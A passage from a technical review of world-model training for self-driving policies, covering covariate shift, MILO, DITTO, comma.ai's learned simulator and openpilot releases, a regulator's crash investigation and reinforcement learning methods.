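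### Lowering the loss without learning to recover

The KL term can fall without the policy learning to correct itself. *Rectify, Don't Regret* examines one way this can happen in networks that predict a car's path, move the car along the first part of it, and then predict again from the new position. If gradients pass through that move, training can change the earlier prediction so that the next one starts from an easier position. The network then avoids the mistake instead of learning to recover from it.

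In the experiments, networks trained with these gradients had their lowest collision rate at exactly the replanning interval used in training, whether that was 1.5, 2 or 3 seconds. Those trained without them improved when they replanned more often than in training. Popov and colleagues can't drop the gradients, because in their method the KL term reaches the policy's action only through the predicted transition. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, the recorded path serves as the target from the drifted position, so the network still gets a direct signal to return. Learning to avoid mistakes is also useful, but it doesn't help a car that a gust of wind or a late actuator has already pushed off course.

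Another problem is that the prior receives the policy's action, but the image it has to match shows the result of the expert's action. Suppose the policy's steering equals the expert's plus a random error. The error had no effect on the recorded outcome, so a model that learns the effect of steering from the policy's actions will underestimate that effect. If the errors have half the standard deviation of the expert's steering, a least-squares fit estimates the effect at 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80% of its true size. If the two standard deviations are equal, the estimate is half the true size.

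A world model with this bias would underestimate how far mistakes carry the car. The bias shrinks as the policy approaches the expert, but Popov and colleagues observed that the world model converged before the policy, so it may have learned partly from poor actions. The same concern applies to MILE as Hu and colleagues describe it in their main text, where the prior also receives the policy's own action. Training the world model on the recorded actions before training a policy in it would avoid the problem.

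### From imagined states to real images

In the car, the policy acts on states that the posterior estimates from real images, whereas it practiced on states predicted by the prior. That practice is useful only if an image taken a meter from the middle of the lane gives a latent state close to those the prior predicted for a car in that position. Training does not enforce this, because the images all come from the expert's path. A view from near the kerb is as new to the encoder as it would be to a cloned policy, so the covariate shift may have moved from the policy to the encoder.

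Popov and colleagues argue that the system maps complicated scenes to a smooth, low-dimensional latent space, in which the policy can return from unusual states to familiar ones. This is plausible for small offsets. If the encoder's output changes gradually as the camera moves sideways, an image taken 20 cm off center maps to a state close to a familiar one, and the model can learn the direction back from the expert's own small deviations. The argument is weaker for a car on the pavement, where the camera may show a wall at close range, a view that no recording contained.

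Researchers could measure the gap in CARLA by placing the car at known offsets, encoding the images from there, and comparing the results with the states that the prior predicts for a car that steered to the same positions. Popov and colleagues report no such measurement. They support the claim indirectly, by showing that the trained policy recovered in the simulator. DINOv2 may explain part of this recovery, since its features come from a much wider range of images than driving recordings offer. Popov and colleagues cite DINOv2 as the main reason their behavior-cloning baseline drove well.

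### What 1.2 seconds can teach

An imagined episode starts from a state the expert visited. The policy with the half-degree heading error moves sideways at 0.13 m/s, so it would drift about 16 cm in 1.2 seconds, a fifth of the way to the lane line. Random samples from the prior can produce larger deviations, but the policy mostly practices on the beginning of a drift.

Short episodes may be enough for lane keeping. A policy that always steers slightly towards the middle can return from further out by repeating the same small correction, as long as it responds the same way at offsets it has not trained on. Short episodes work less well for decisions whose consequences arrive late. A car that pulls out to overtake may face oncoming traffic four seconds later, and a 1.2-second episode is too short to include both events.

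*Rectify, Don't Regret* gives some idea of how long a policy's own errors take to cause collisions. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, it compared networks trained on their own rollouts with networks trained only on recordings, with both replanning every half second. Their collision rates were indistinguishable for the first 1.5 seconds, and the gap then widened to 1.7 percentage points at six seconds. These are times within the test, not lengths of training episodes, but they suggest that a policy's own errors cause few collisions over the span that Popov and colleagues use for training.

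MILE's training sequences cover 2.4 seconds at five frames a second. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models* (2026) describes imagined rollouts of three seconds, in six half-second steps. Longer rollouts give the model's errors more time to accumulate. Checking the model on short predictions offers little protection, because short-horizon accuracy often fails to predict how safely a system drives in closed loop, according to the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026).

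### Tests in two simulators

For their CARLA experiments, Popov and colleagues recorded 50,000 episodes of the same kind of expert that MILE learned from, and trained for five days on 16 GPUs. They say MILE used 242,000 episodes, but that number seems to be its 2.9 million frames divided by 12. MILE's frames were recorded at 25 Hz, so they cover about 32 hours of driving. The new system learned from about 17 hours, roughly half as much data as MILE, although it had only about a fifth as many episodes by their count.

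They then repeated MILE's test in Town05 under new weather. Over three runs, the system had a driving score of 70.0 ± 0.2, compared with 61.1 ± 3.2 for MILE and 88.4 for the expert. Two systems that also used lidar had similar scores in their own papers, 70.0 for TF++ and 73.2 for ReasonNet, though ReasonNet's test did not include the new weather.

Popov and colleagues report an average driving score of 70, which does not quite match their other figures. They give a route completion of 100.0% and an average infraction penalty of 80.0 on a scale of 100, so the driving score should be about 80. Either score would put the system ahead of MILE, but it also had a different encoder, frame rate and training recipe, so its lead does not measure the effect of the world model. Hu and colleagues had found that MILE's driving score did not fall when they removed the KL term.

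The more relevant experiment is a comparison in Town02 with a behavior-cloning version of the same system.

| Town02 result | With world model | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed without a crash | 80% | 30% |
| Distance driven | 0.9 km | 0.8 km |
| Driving score | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Cumulative reward | 3,500 | 2,937 |

The difference in crash-free routes is much larger than the difference in driving score, partly because a crash lowers the score without reducing it to zero. The cloned policy covered almost as much ground but crashed more often, as one would expect from a policy that drifts and does not correct itself.

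Popov and colleagues give neither the number of routes nor the spread between runs. The percentages are consistent with ten routes, with eight successes for one policy and three for the other. With ten routes, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. With a hundred routes, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

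The comparison also changed two things at once. The behavior-cloning version had no world model or KL term, and its state estimator passed on the mean of the posterior instead of a random sample. Sampling adds noise, which during training can by itself make a policy more tolerant of small deviations. In a footnote, Popov and colleagues say that adding stochastic sampling to behavior cloning improved the results slightly but still led to drifting and collisions, and that in their experience ten times more data does not fix the problem either. They give no figures for either statement. Removing the world model also removed the practice on states from the prior, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from that practice and how much from the KL gradient.

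Popov and colleagues next pushed the car off course by overriding the policy for 300 ms (three frames) with a 30° steering command to the left or right, then giving control back. If 30° is the angle of the front wheels, a car with a wheelbase of 2.9 m moving at 5 m/s turns by about 17° in that time. It then moves toward the lane line at about 1.5 m/s and crosses it in less than half a second, far faster than any drift in an ordinary 1.2-second episode. On a route with two right-angle turns, the cloned policy hit the guardrail after the second push, while the policy trained with the world model completed the route. In other examples, the policy trained with the world model returned to normal driving from the pavement and from the oncoming lane.

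These examples are encouraging because the recordings almost certainly didn't contain such positions. They are also directly relevant to self-induced shift, even though the push came from outside. But individual examples don't show how often either policy fails, which would require counting pushes and recoveries for both policies on the same routes.

For the last experiment, Popov and colleagues trained the system on 450 hours of real driving from several locations, which took 15 days on 64 GPUs, and tested it in DRIVE Sim, NVIDIA's more realistic simulator. They delayed the policy's commands by about 250 ms. At 15 m/s a car travels almost 4 m in that time, so each correction arrives late and the car tends to overshoot. They report that the policy recovered effectively and show this in videos. Moving from real recordings to a simulator is also a form of external shift, and the system handled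 it without further training. However, they did not test a behavior-cloning policy for comparison or report a score.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no follow-up by the same team and no independent replication. The evidence that this method teaches recovery is still mainly the Town02 comparison and the videos.

### MILO and the value of bad driving

Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, had approached the problem from theory. Their method, MILO, learns from a small set of an expert's states and actions and a large set of transitions (state, action, next state) from a policy that may be much worse. A poor driver visits states that an expert avoids, so the world model can learn from these transitions what happens there.

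MILO first fits a world model to the large set. It then computes a penalty b for each state and action, which is high where the data give the model little support. In practice, Chang and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and used the largest disagreement between any two of them as the penalty. Finally, MILO trains a policy inside the model with the objective

min over π, max over f: E_π[ f(s, a) + b(s, a) ] − E_expert[ f(s, a) ]

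where E_π is an average over the states and actions that the policy π produces in the model, and f is a cost function from a fixed set. Nobody knows the true cost, so the policy has to come close to the expert under the least favorable cost in the set. The penalty discourages it from going where the model may be wrong. In practice MILO also includes a behavior-cloning term, like Popov and colleagues' loss.

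For a task of H steps, the extra cost of MILO's policy compared with the expert is, with high probability, at most

8H² · E_expert[ min(σ, 1) ] + 2H · √( ln(2|F| / δ) / 2n )

Here σ bounds the model's error for a given state and action, n is the number of expert examples, |F| is the number of cost functions in the set, and δ controls the probability that the bound fails. The term with n grows only linearly with H, while the corresponding term for behavior cloning grows with H². The model's error enters only as an average over the states the expert visits. Large errors elsewhere don't affect the bound, because the penalty keeps the policy from exploiting them.

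The quadratic growth remains, but it now multiplies the model's error. In a one-minute drive of 600 steps, 8H² is 2.88 million, so the average error along the expert's path would have to be about one in a million to keep that term below 3. This is a worst-case bound, and real driving should tolerate larger errors.

The guarantee also requires that the true dynamics, the true cost and the expert's policy all lie within the sets that the algorithm searches. The uncertainty estimate must be correct for every state and action, which disagreement between networks does not ensure. For the error along the expert's path to shrink with more data, the large dataset must cover the states that the expert visits. Popov and colleagues fairly object that MILO assumes direct access to the state of the world, whereas a car has only noisy sensors. Their objection that it works with a finite set of states is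 unfair, since Chang and colleagues also prove results for two classes of continuous models.

Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with a million transitions from behavior policies that performed at 25% to 66% of the expert's level. They kept expert data scarce because behavior cloning does well on these tasks with even one complete demonstration. MILO came close to the expert on three of the five robots and beat behavior cloning on all five. The researchers then repeated the experiment with worse and worse behavior policies as a stand-in for poorer coverage.

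| Robot | Original data (about 50% of expert) | About 25% of expert | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The entries are MILO's performance as a fraction of the expert's. For the hopper, the first two behavior policies performed at about 25% and 12% of the expert. Some results hold up well, but the half-cheetah falls from 0.96 to 0.01 in one step, and the method gives users no warning beforehand.

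Popov and colleagues train on expert recordings alone. Chang and colleagues state that any algorithm that does so will suffer from covariate shift in the worst case. This is because, if no recording shows what happens near the kerb, two worlds that differ only there produce identical recordings, and no training method can determine which of them the car is in. Lane keeping is probably not the worst case, because roads are much the same 50 cm to the right and a network can generalize over that distance. The limit matters more for skids, collisions and other drivers' reactions to dangerous maneuvers.

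### DITTO and matching states instead of actions

DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues (2023), in *DITTO*, kept the latent world model and changed how the policy learns from it. They train the world model first, on recorded actions, so a policy's errors cannot distort what it learns about the effects of actions. Then they encode the expert's recordings into latent states. The policy starts from one of these states, acts in the model for 15 steps, and receives a reward at each step for being close to the state that the expert was in at that moment:

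r = (z_expert · z_policy) / max(‖z_expert‖, ‖z_policy‖)²

The reward is 1 if the two vectors are identical, and 0.5 if they point in the same direction but one is half as long as the other.

The loss does not penalize acting differently from the expert. In the one-number example, this means setting w to 0, and the best response to an offset of 0.5 is to steer all the way back. The policy learns by reinforcement learning, with a second network that estimates future reward, so training can credit an action for its effect several steps later.

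The reward of DeMoss and colleagues and the KL term of Popov and colleagues both compare the car's state with the expert's at the same moment, which is a drawback in traffic. If the car waits a second longer than the expert did to let someone cross, it falls behind the recording, and the reward favors catching up. DeMoss and colleagues originally defined the reward by the nearest expert state at any time, which would avoid this, but searching all the expert's states at every step took too much computation.

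Their theoretical argument uses a bound on the difference between the expert's total reward and the policy's:

α · R / (1 − γ)² + R / (1 − γ) · D

R is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount factor for later rewards, and D measures how much the policy's states and actions in the model differ from the expert's in the real environment. Training reduces D. α is an upper bound on the model's error that must hold for every state and action. With R = 1 and DeMoss and colleagues' γ of 0.95, the largest possible total reward is 20, and a model error of 1% already allows a difference of 4. They say more data could in principle reduce α, but more recordings of careful driving would not reduce the model's error for a car mounting the kerb. MILO needs an accurate model only on the expert's path because it penalizes uncertainty, but DITTO has no such penalty.

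DeMoss and colleagues tested DITTO on five Atari games, training the world model on 1,000 recorded games and the policy on between 4 and 1,000 expert games. DITTO matched or exceeded the expert's average score in all five. Most of the other methods also did so in two of the games, even with the fewest demonstrations. World models trained on recordings of a much weaker player worked about as well as those trained on the expert's games. The researchers think both sets of recordings covered the games similarly well, and conclude that coverage matters for learning the dynamics but the player's skill does not.

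They also varied the rollout length. In Breakout, nine steps worked best, and longer rollouts did not help further. This supports learning over several steps, but the best length presumably depends on how soon a mistake shows its effects. Atari is also much easier than driving, because the screen shows nearly everything that matters and the other objects follow simple rules.

### Steering back at run time

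In robotics, *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) instead uses the world model to steer the robot back to familiar latent states while it is working, in tasks such as hanging up a tool. Sun and Song train one policy on expert demonstrations and do not change it afterwards. At each step, they measure the distance between the current latent state and the nearest state in the demonstrations. If it exceeds a threshold, they use the world model to predict where the planned action would lead, and adjust the action so that the predicted state lies closer to the expert's.

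This separates imitation from recovery, so the two don't have to be balanced in a single loss. With a fifth of the usual demonstrations, the success rate rose from 68% to 85% on a two-armed transport task and from 27% to 39% on a tool-hanging task. A simpler method, adding the policy's own successful attempts to the training data and cloning again, achieved part of this gain, with success rates of 79% and 29%.

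Sun and Song also reduce the mismatch between imagined and encoded states. They save copies of the policy at several points in its training, let each copy act in the environment, and train the world model on all the resulting data, including failures. The model therefore learns to predict the encoder's output for real images of a robot that has made mistakes, whereas Popov and colleagues train their model only on images from an expert's path. Collecting data on failures is easy with a robot arm and a cup, or in CARLA, but on a public road it would mean letting half-trained policies drive, which learning in the latent space was meant to avoid.

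## Training a policy in driving video that a world model generates

A policy that practices on latent states later drives on camera images, and nothing in its training ensures that the two match when the car is out of position. If the world model also generates images, the policy can practice on the kind of input it will receive in the car. The American company comma.ai uses this approach in a product, a $999 windscreen-mounted device that runs the open-source driver-assistance program openpilot. The program steers the car, and on some car models also controls its speed, while the driver supervises. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes how the company trains the driving policy.

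comma.ai met the drift problem early. Its founder George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), in *Imitation Learning*, recalls a cloned steering network that drove for maybe ten seconds before it drifted to one side of the lane. The company's first remedy was a second network that located the two lane lines. For a car 0.5 m too far left in a 3.5 m lane, the lines are 1.25 m to the left and 2.25 m to the right, so their average position is 0.5 m to the right, and openpilot corrected the steering in proportion. This worked well enough to ship. However, no sensor measures where a lane line is, and the term has no clear definition, so comma.ai wanted to learn the correction from driving itself.

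### From a steering command to the next frame

Training starts from a short recording of a person driving. A compressor network turns each camera frame into a grid of latent numbers, and a matching decoder turns the grid back into a picture. Goff and colleagues took their compressor from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. comma.ai later built its own, described in its release post *openpilot 0.11* (2026). This compressor reduces a narrow and a wide view, each 128 × 256 pixels, to 16,384 numbers, a twelfth of the original count. That is still 32 times the size of MILE's latent state, because the numbers must hold enough detail to redraw the road.

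The policy takes the frames as input and outputs a curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. A vehicle model, a set of equations for the car's motion, converts the curvature into the car's next pose (its position and orientation). At 20 m/s, a curvature of 0.001 per meter moves the car sideways by ½ × 0.001 × 20² × 0.2², or 8 mm, in one frame of 0.2 seconds. If the policy holds that curvature for one second, the car moves 20 cm sideways.

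A diffusion transformer then generates the next latent frame from the earlier frames and the new pose. A transformer is a network that can relate any part of its input to any other part, and diffusion means that it starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps. In openpilot 0.11, comma.ai trains it with a method called rectified flow. Training mixes a real latent value z with noise ε in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

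z(τ) = (1 − τ)z + τε

The network learns to predict ε − z, the noise minus the true value. To generate a frame, it starts from pure noise and subtracts a fifteenth of the predicted difference at each of 15 steps. If the true value is 2 and the noise is −1, the difference is −3, so each step adds 0.2 and the value reaches 2 after the last step. In practice, the network's estimate of the difference changes from step to step.

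The decoder turns the new latent frame into an image, the policy responds to it, and the loop repeats. On one graphics processor, the 2026 version generates 12.2 frames a second, or about 2.4 seconds of driving per second of computing.

Training also requires a correct action for each generated situation. Goff and colleagues added a plan head to the diffusion transformer, an extra output that predicts the path the car should take from its current position, and trained it on the paths that people drove. During a rollout, the plan head supplies the correct action, and training adjusts the policy to match it. The plan head takes the place of the expert who, in DAgger, labels the states the policy reaches. Because the policy learns by ordinary supervised learning, this method does not need gradients through the predicted transition, unlike the method of Popov and colleagues.

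Training in generated video is on-policy, meaning that the policy learns from situations its own actions produced. Many machines generate rollouts in parallel using the latest saved copy of the policy, while others update the policy. The copy is always slightly out of date, so comma.ai calls the scheme "near on-policy".

### Why the world model has to see the future

The plan head learned from human driving, so it could easily inherit the fault it is supposed to correct. Suppose the generated car has drifted half a meter to the left and now points straight ahead. In the recordings, a human driver who is half a meter off center is most likely to continue straight for a while, because the driver hasn't noticed or doesn't mind. A model given only the past will predict the same, and the policy will learn to stay off center.

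Goff and colleagues use future anchoring to bring a drifting car back to the human driver's path. They give the world model the past frames and some real frames from later in the same recording, which show where the car will be. The model must then generate frames and a plan that connect the car's drifted position to that later one.

A toy calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let x be the car's offset from the middle of the lane, and suppose that drivers wander at random, with each small sideways movement independent of the last and zero on average. If the model knows only that the offset is 0.5 m now, its best prediction for any later time is still 0.5 m. If it also knows that the offset will be 0 after T seconds, the expected offset after t seconds is

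E[x(t)] = 0.5 × (1 − t/T)

With T = 5, that gives 0.4 m after one second and 0 m after five seconds. Real drivers correct themselves, so a model without an anchor should show a weak pull towards the middle of the lane, but this would teach a policy little about recovery.

comma.ai's companion post to *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) shows one such case. The researchers commanded a 0.5 m deviation to the left and then let two versions of the model continue. The anchored version returned the car to the human's path, which the version that saw only the past could not be relied on to do. One rollout is an illustration and not a measurement, but the policy results below depend on the same mechanism.

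The policy never receives the anchor, in training or in the car. Its input is the drifted images, and its training target is a plan made with knowledge of the future. Over many examples, it has to learn from the images alone which way to correct. The same offset needs a sharper correction as the rollout approaches the anchor, because the plan has less time left. To move 0.5 m sideways and end with no sideways speed, a car needs a lateral acceleration of about 0.08 m/s² if it has five seconds and 2 m/s² if it has one. The policy has no way to determine how far away the anchor is, so it presumably learns a correction somewhere in between.

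Anchoring also has what seems to be a drawback, because it makes events in the generated world depend partly on what happened to the human driver. In the companion post's examples, the generated scene changes to fit the known future. If the recording ends with the car beyond a junction, the traffic light turns green. This keeps the images consistent with the plan. But if the policy brakes too late behind a van, the rollout still has to end in a recorded scene in which nobody crashed. An anchored model should therefore be much better at showing how to recover from a mistake than at showing its consequences.

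### Errors that build up in the video

The world model has a covariate shift problem of its own. It learns to predict each frame from real ones, but in a rollout it predicts from frames it generated itself, and the slight flaws in those frames affect its next prediction.

Goff and colleagues use noise augmentation. They vary the amount of noise on the frames during training and give the model the noise level as an input, so it learns to continue from imperfect frames. The 2026 version does the same and also keeps rollouts short, with two seconds of past frames, up to seven seconds of generated driving, and one second of future frames.

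Training in generated video only partly remedies covariate shift. Harald Schäfer, writing as comma.ai's head of autonomy in *Autonomy* (2024), said that a simulator trained to predict one step ahead can diverge, especially in longer simulations. Schäfer proposed rolling out whole sequences and rewarding the model for realistic ones, which would make training the simulator itself a reinforcement learning problem. comma.ai's later posts on the 0.10 and 0.11 releases do not describe this step.

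When Goff and colleagues commanded sideways moves, the generated video showed smaller ones. If the video shows the car moving 0.4 m where the vehicle model calculated 0.5 m, the policy practices recovering from smaller drifts than its errors would cause on a road. The car's position in the frame also differs from its position in the pose data. Later in 2025, comma.ai removed global position data from the model's inputs, partly because generated frames would not match it exactly. The company doubled the model to a billion parameters so that it could infer the position from the images.

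openpilot 0.11 tackles the weak response with classifier-free guidance. The model makes one prediction with the action and another without it, then exaggerates the difference. In the usual form of the method,

guided prediction = without + 2.0 × (with − without)

so if a lane line shifts by one pixel without the action and by three with it, the guided frame shifts it by five. comma.ai's plots compare the commanded movement with the movement that a separate network measured in the generated video, and the two agree much better with guidance. The guidance strength of 2.0 is a setting that engineers choose, though, and nothing guarantees that it makes the response exactly right at every speed and offset.

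### The reprojective simulator

comma.ai did not need a learned world model to begin on-policy training. Since 2022 it had shipped policies trained in a reprojective simulator, which works by geometry. The simulator estimates the distance to every point in a recorded frame, places the points in three-dimensional space, and redraws them from wherever the policy has taken the car. It fills in whatever the original camera could not see.

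The drawback is that an error in the estimated distance distorts the image more as the car moves farther. Suppose a post is 10 m ahead but the simulator places it at 12.5 m. If the car moves 0.5 m sideways, the post should shift by 2.9°, and the simulator shifts it by 2.3°. If the car moves 4 m, the post should shift by 21.8°, and the simulator shifts it by 17.7°, an easily visible difference. comma.ai therefore keeps the simulated car within about 4 m of where the human drove.

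The companion post lists several other limits:

- The scene is static. If the policy swerves towards a car in the next lane, that car carries on as recorded, though a real driver might react.
- The areas that the simulator has to invent, such as the road behind a parked lorry, contain visible flaws.
- Reflections and lights have no proper distance, so night scenes look wrong.

The 4 m limit matters most for speed. A policy that drives 1 m/s slower than the human falls 4 m behind in four seconds, and one that drives 5 m/s slower does so in less than one second. According to *openpilot 0.11*, this narrow range is why earlier versions did not settle at a reasonable speed on the highway, a familiar complaint. Their training could rarely show them how to speed up or slow down to a reasonable speed.

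### How a policy cheats, and the 700-bit limit

The most awkward problem with reprojection is that its distortions reveal how far the simulated car is from the human's path. On that path, the simulator doesn't need to change the image. Half a meter to the left, it has to distort the image in a particular way, and the distortion grows with the distance. A policy can therefore learn to use the distortion to steer back, which comma.ai calls cheating. This works perfectly in the simulator, but real camera images have no such distortion, so on the road the policy always behaves as if it were on the right path and doesn't correct a drift.

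Goff and colleagues counter it with an information bottleneck, which limits the output of the network that processes the images to about 700 bits per frame. That is less than a thousandth of the 786,432 bits in an uncompressed 128 × 256 color image. The limit is meant to make the network keep the information needed to plan a path, such as the shape of the road and the position of the car ahead, and discard subtle distortions.

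The limit is a compromise. According to the *0.9.0 Release* notes (2022), comma.ai raised it from around 70 bits to about 700, and the model became "dramatically more accurate". The earlier models had evidently been losing useful information. But the same release also introduced a new reprojective simulator, so the higher limit may not account for all of the improvement.

The flaws in generated video should be less predictable than those in geometric video, and comma.ai expects cheating to disappear as long as the policy is smaller than the simulator. The world model in openpilot 0.11 has two billion parameters, and the policy is a small fraction of that size. That expectation seems optimistic, because a small network can easily learn a simple cue, and a generated frame might contain one, such as a slight blur that increases with the length of the rollout. However, comma.ai found that image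 quality improved with more data and parameters, so a larger world model does offer a way to reduce flaws without writing new rules.

### Results in simulation

Goff and colleagues trained one policy only on recordings (off-policy), one in the reprojective simulator, and one in the world model. They tested in closed-loop simulation whether each policy settled the car in the middle of the lane and completed a lane change. They also measured each policy's open-loop error on recordings.

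| Training | Lane centering | Lane changes | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Reprojective simulator | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy that copied the human most closely on recordings was by far the worst driver, failing to center itself in 19 of 24 tests. A team that chose its policy by open-loop error would have picked it. The gap between training on recordings and training on-policy is far too large to be due to chance, even in such small tests. It is the clearest evidence in this line of work that practicing on mistakes in generated video reduces self-induced shift.

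The results do not favor the world model over reprojection. One missed lane change in 20 is not a meaningful difference, and both policies centered themselves every time. The world model's open-loop error is about 7% higher than the reprojective simulator's, which could reflect flaws in the generated video or be harmless. Goff and colleagues showed that a learned simulator can replace a geometric one for these tasks without hand-written rules about depth or lanes.

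The tasks were narrow, though. The trained policy controlled only the steering, while a classical adaptive cruise control, which follows the vehicle ahead at a set distance, handled the speed. Lane centering and lane changes also stay well within the 4 m that reprojection can handle, so the tests left out the situations where a learned simulator ought to have an advantage.

### From steering to speed

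Schäfer had hoped to ship a policy trained in the learned simulator by the end of October 2024. The paper's method reached openpilot later, partly in version 0.10 in August 2025 and fully in version 0.11 in March 2026.

| Version | Training video | Source of the correct steering action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 series, from November 2022 | reprojected recordings | hand-tuned optimizer |
| 0.10, August 2025 | reprojected recordings | world model |
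| 0.11, March 2026 | world model | world model |

The optimizer in the first row is model predictive control, a program that repeatedly calculates the best feasible path to a target. Before 0.10, the driving model predicted where a human would be, and the optimizer worked out how to get there from the car's actual position. The optimizer needed careful tuning to keep its corrections from being sluggish or jerky. The *0.10.0 Release* notes (2025) say that the world model's plans replaced it, both for steering and for speed in Experimental mode, a setting for features that comma.ai does not yet consider ready for regular use. *openpilot 0.10* (2025) reports that the company also passed the reprojected frames through the world model's compressor and back before training on them, to check whether the detail lost in compression did harm, and found the effect negligible.

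During rollouts, comma.ai adds errors to the steering, the brakes and the timing of commands so that the policy gets used to an imperfect car. *openpilot 0.10.3* changed these errors to start from zero, and describes the change as necessary for training in the world model. This is probably because the reprojective simulator can start a rollout with the car already out of place, while the world model first needs two seconds of real frames, which show the car where the human drove it. Any drift in the generated video therefore has to develop from normal driving.

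Speed control has changed more slowly than steering. In Chill mode, its ordinary setting, openpilot 0.10 still used a classical rule that slows the car based on an estimate of the vehicle ahead. comma.ai improved that estimate in the same release. Training for the estimate had ignored 78% of low-speed frames, and new filtering cut this to 52%, which helped openpilot detect a stopped car when approaching slowly. The team tested the change in 25 CARLA scenarios, each with a stopped car ahead.

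Version 0.11 gave Experimental mode a policy trained to make large speed changes in generated video. comma.ai reports that the policy settles at a suitable speed on an empty highway from various starting speeds, and reacts better to parked cars. The company's main evidence from real driving is that people on its nightly test version now use Experimental mode more than the classical cruise control. These users volunteered to run unfinished software, and their preference is weak evidence of how the policy handles a rare emergency.

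### What time engaged can and can't measure

Goff and colleagues also report the share of driving time for which 500 openpilot users had the system engaged. Schäfer gives a similar figure for the whole fleet in 2024, when openpilot drove more than half of the miles on over 10,000 devices. These figures are useful evidence about drift, because drivers would switch off a policy that wandered out of its lane every ten seconds, the fault that Hotz described.

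The share of miles driven with the system engaged doesn't measure safety. Drivers choose when to engage the system, and they mostly do so where it works. Crashes are also too rare to affect the number. If 500 people each drive 1,000 miles a month with the system engaged for half of those miles, and it causes one serious crash every 2.5 million miles, the chance of seeing no serious crash in a month's 250,000 engaged miles is about 90%. A system that people trust too much would score better, because they would leave it on in situations that it can't handle.

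In September 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into comma.ai's devices. Lambert reports that the investigation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane (*NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, 2026). The crashes killed three people and injured eleven. The regulator's early review suggests that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

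None of this shows that training in a world model caused a crash. The investigation is preliminary, and a device that was switched on may not have been in control of the car. The fatal crash in the public data happened in Louisiana in February 2026, before 0.11 came out, and comma.ai said that the device appeared to be running third-party software. The Chinese trade outlet 汽车商业评论 also points out, in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), that on some cars openpilot only steers, while the manufacturer's cruise control follows and brakes. But the crashes do involve a part of driving that the 2025 experiments left out, because a car that stays centered in its lane can still hit a stationary fire engine.

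### An outside test of openpilot

In a later, much broader independent test, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Lao Siji*) ran a shipped openpilot model on 433 reconstructed street scenes in AlpaSim. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 m from its route. Otherwise the score depends on how far the car gets, up to a maximum of 1. The model averaged 0.377 and scored zero in 247 scenes. In 132 of those it left the road or the route, and in 38 it hit something in front.

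The low score mostly reflects a mismatch between the model and the test. The shipped model has no route input and can't turn at junctions, and it hadn't been trained on AlpaSim's images. Gao, Liu and colleagues added a route input and trained the model further on human recordings, which raised the score to 0.766. Training on corrections for the model's mistakes in the rebuilt scenes then raised it to 0.907, with about 35 zero scores. So even a policy from a company that trains on-policy gained from more on-policy training when its task and surroundings changed.

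One weakness of the shipped model looks like drift in speed. In closed loop its plans tended to slow towards a stop, and on HUGSIM it completed only 22% of a route on average. Once the car has slowed down, the policy's input includes a history of slow driving, and it may plan to go slower still, much as in the yellow-light example of Spencer and colleagues. The unfamiliar images may also have made the policy cautious, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

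Braking for other vehicles improved much less. The final system still uses a rule to limit the car's speed based on openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead. When Gao, Liu and colleagues removed the limit, the number of scenes with a front collision rose from 15 to 76. The extra training did not reduce these collisions, but it never gave the policy a target for slowing down, so nobody has yet shown whether the policy could learn to brake this way.

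## Reinforcement learning inside a world model

When comma.ai trains a policy in generated video, the target is still a path that a human driver could have taken. Reinforcement learning replaces that target with a reward, a number that scores the outcome, so training doesn't require knowing the correct action in advance. The policy acts, the world model predicts what follows, a reward function scores the prediction, and an update makes high-scoring actions more likely.

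Suppose a human driver passed a parked van with 0.5 m to spare. One planned path runs 0.6 m further from the van than the human's, and another runs 0.6 m closer. An imitation loss based on distance from the human's path penalizes both equally, although the first is harmless and the second hits the van. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about comfort, in which two paths are equally far from the expert's but only one brakes and accelerates needlessly. A reward can score such paths differently. It can also favor a correction near the kerb or an action whose benefit comes several seconds later.

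A reward only scores the actions the policy has tried, whereas the expert in DAgger supplies the correct action. The policy therefore needs many attempts, some of them good, and the world model has to predict the consequences of the bad ones. Someone also has to define a reward function that scores good driving.

### Updating a policy from rewards

Most of this work uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, trains a value network V alongside the policy, which estimates the total future reward from a given state. After each action, PPO compares the result with that estimate:

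δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the value network expects a total of 5.0, the policy steers towards the kerb and receives 0.2, and the network then expects 4.6. With γ = 0.95, δ is −0.43, so the action turned out worse than expected. A discounted sum of these differences over the rest of the rollout gives the action's advantage, A. The update then maximizes

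min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If A = 2, ε = 0.2 and the old probability was 0.20, the objective stops growing once the new probability reaches 0.24. The limit is there because the rollouts came from the old policy and are a poor guide to a very different one. PPO doesn't require a learned world model, and other researchers use it for large-scale self-play in simple hand-written simulators.

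Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) came out of work on language models in 2024 and needs no value network. It samples a group of actions or whole paths from the same starting point and compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

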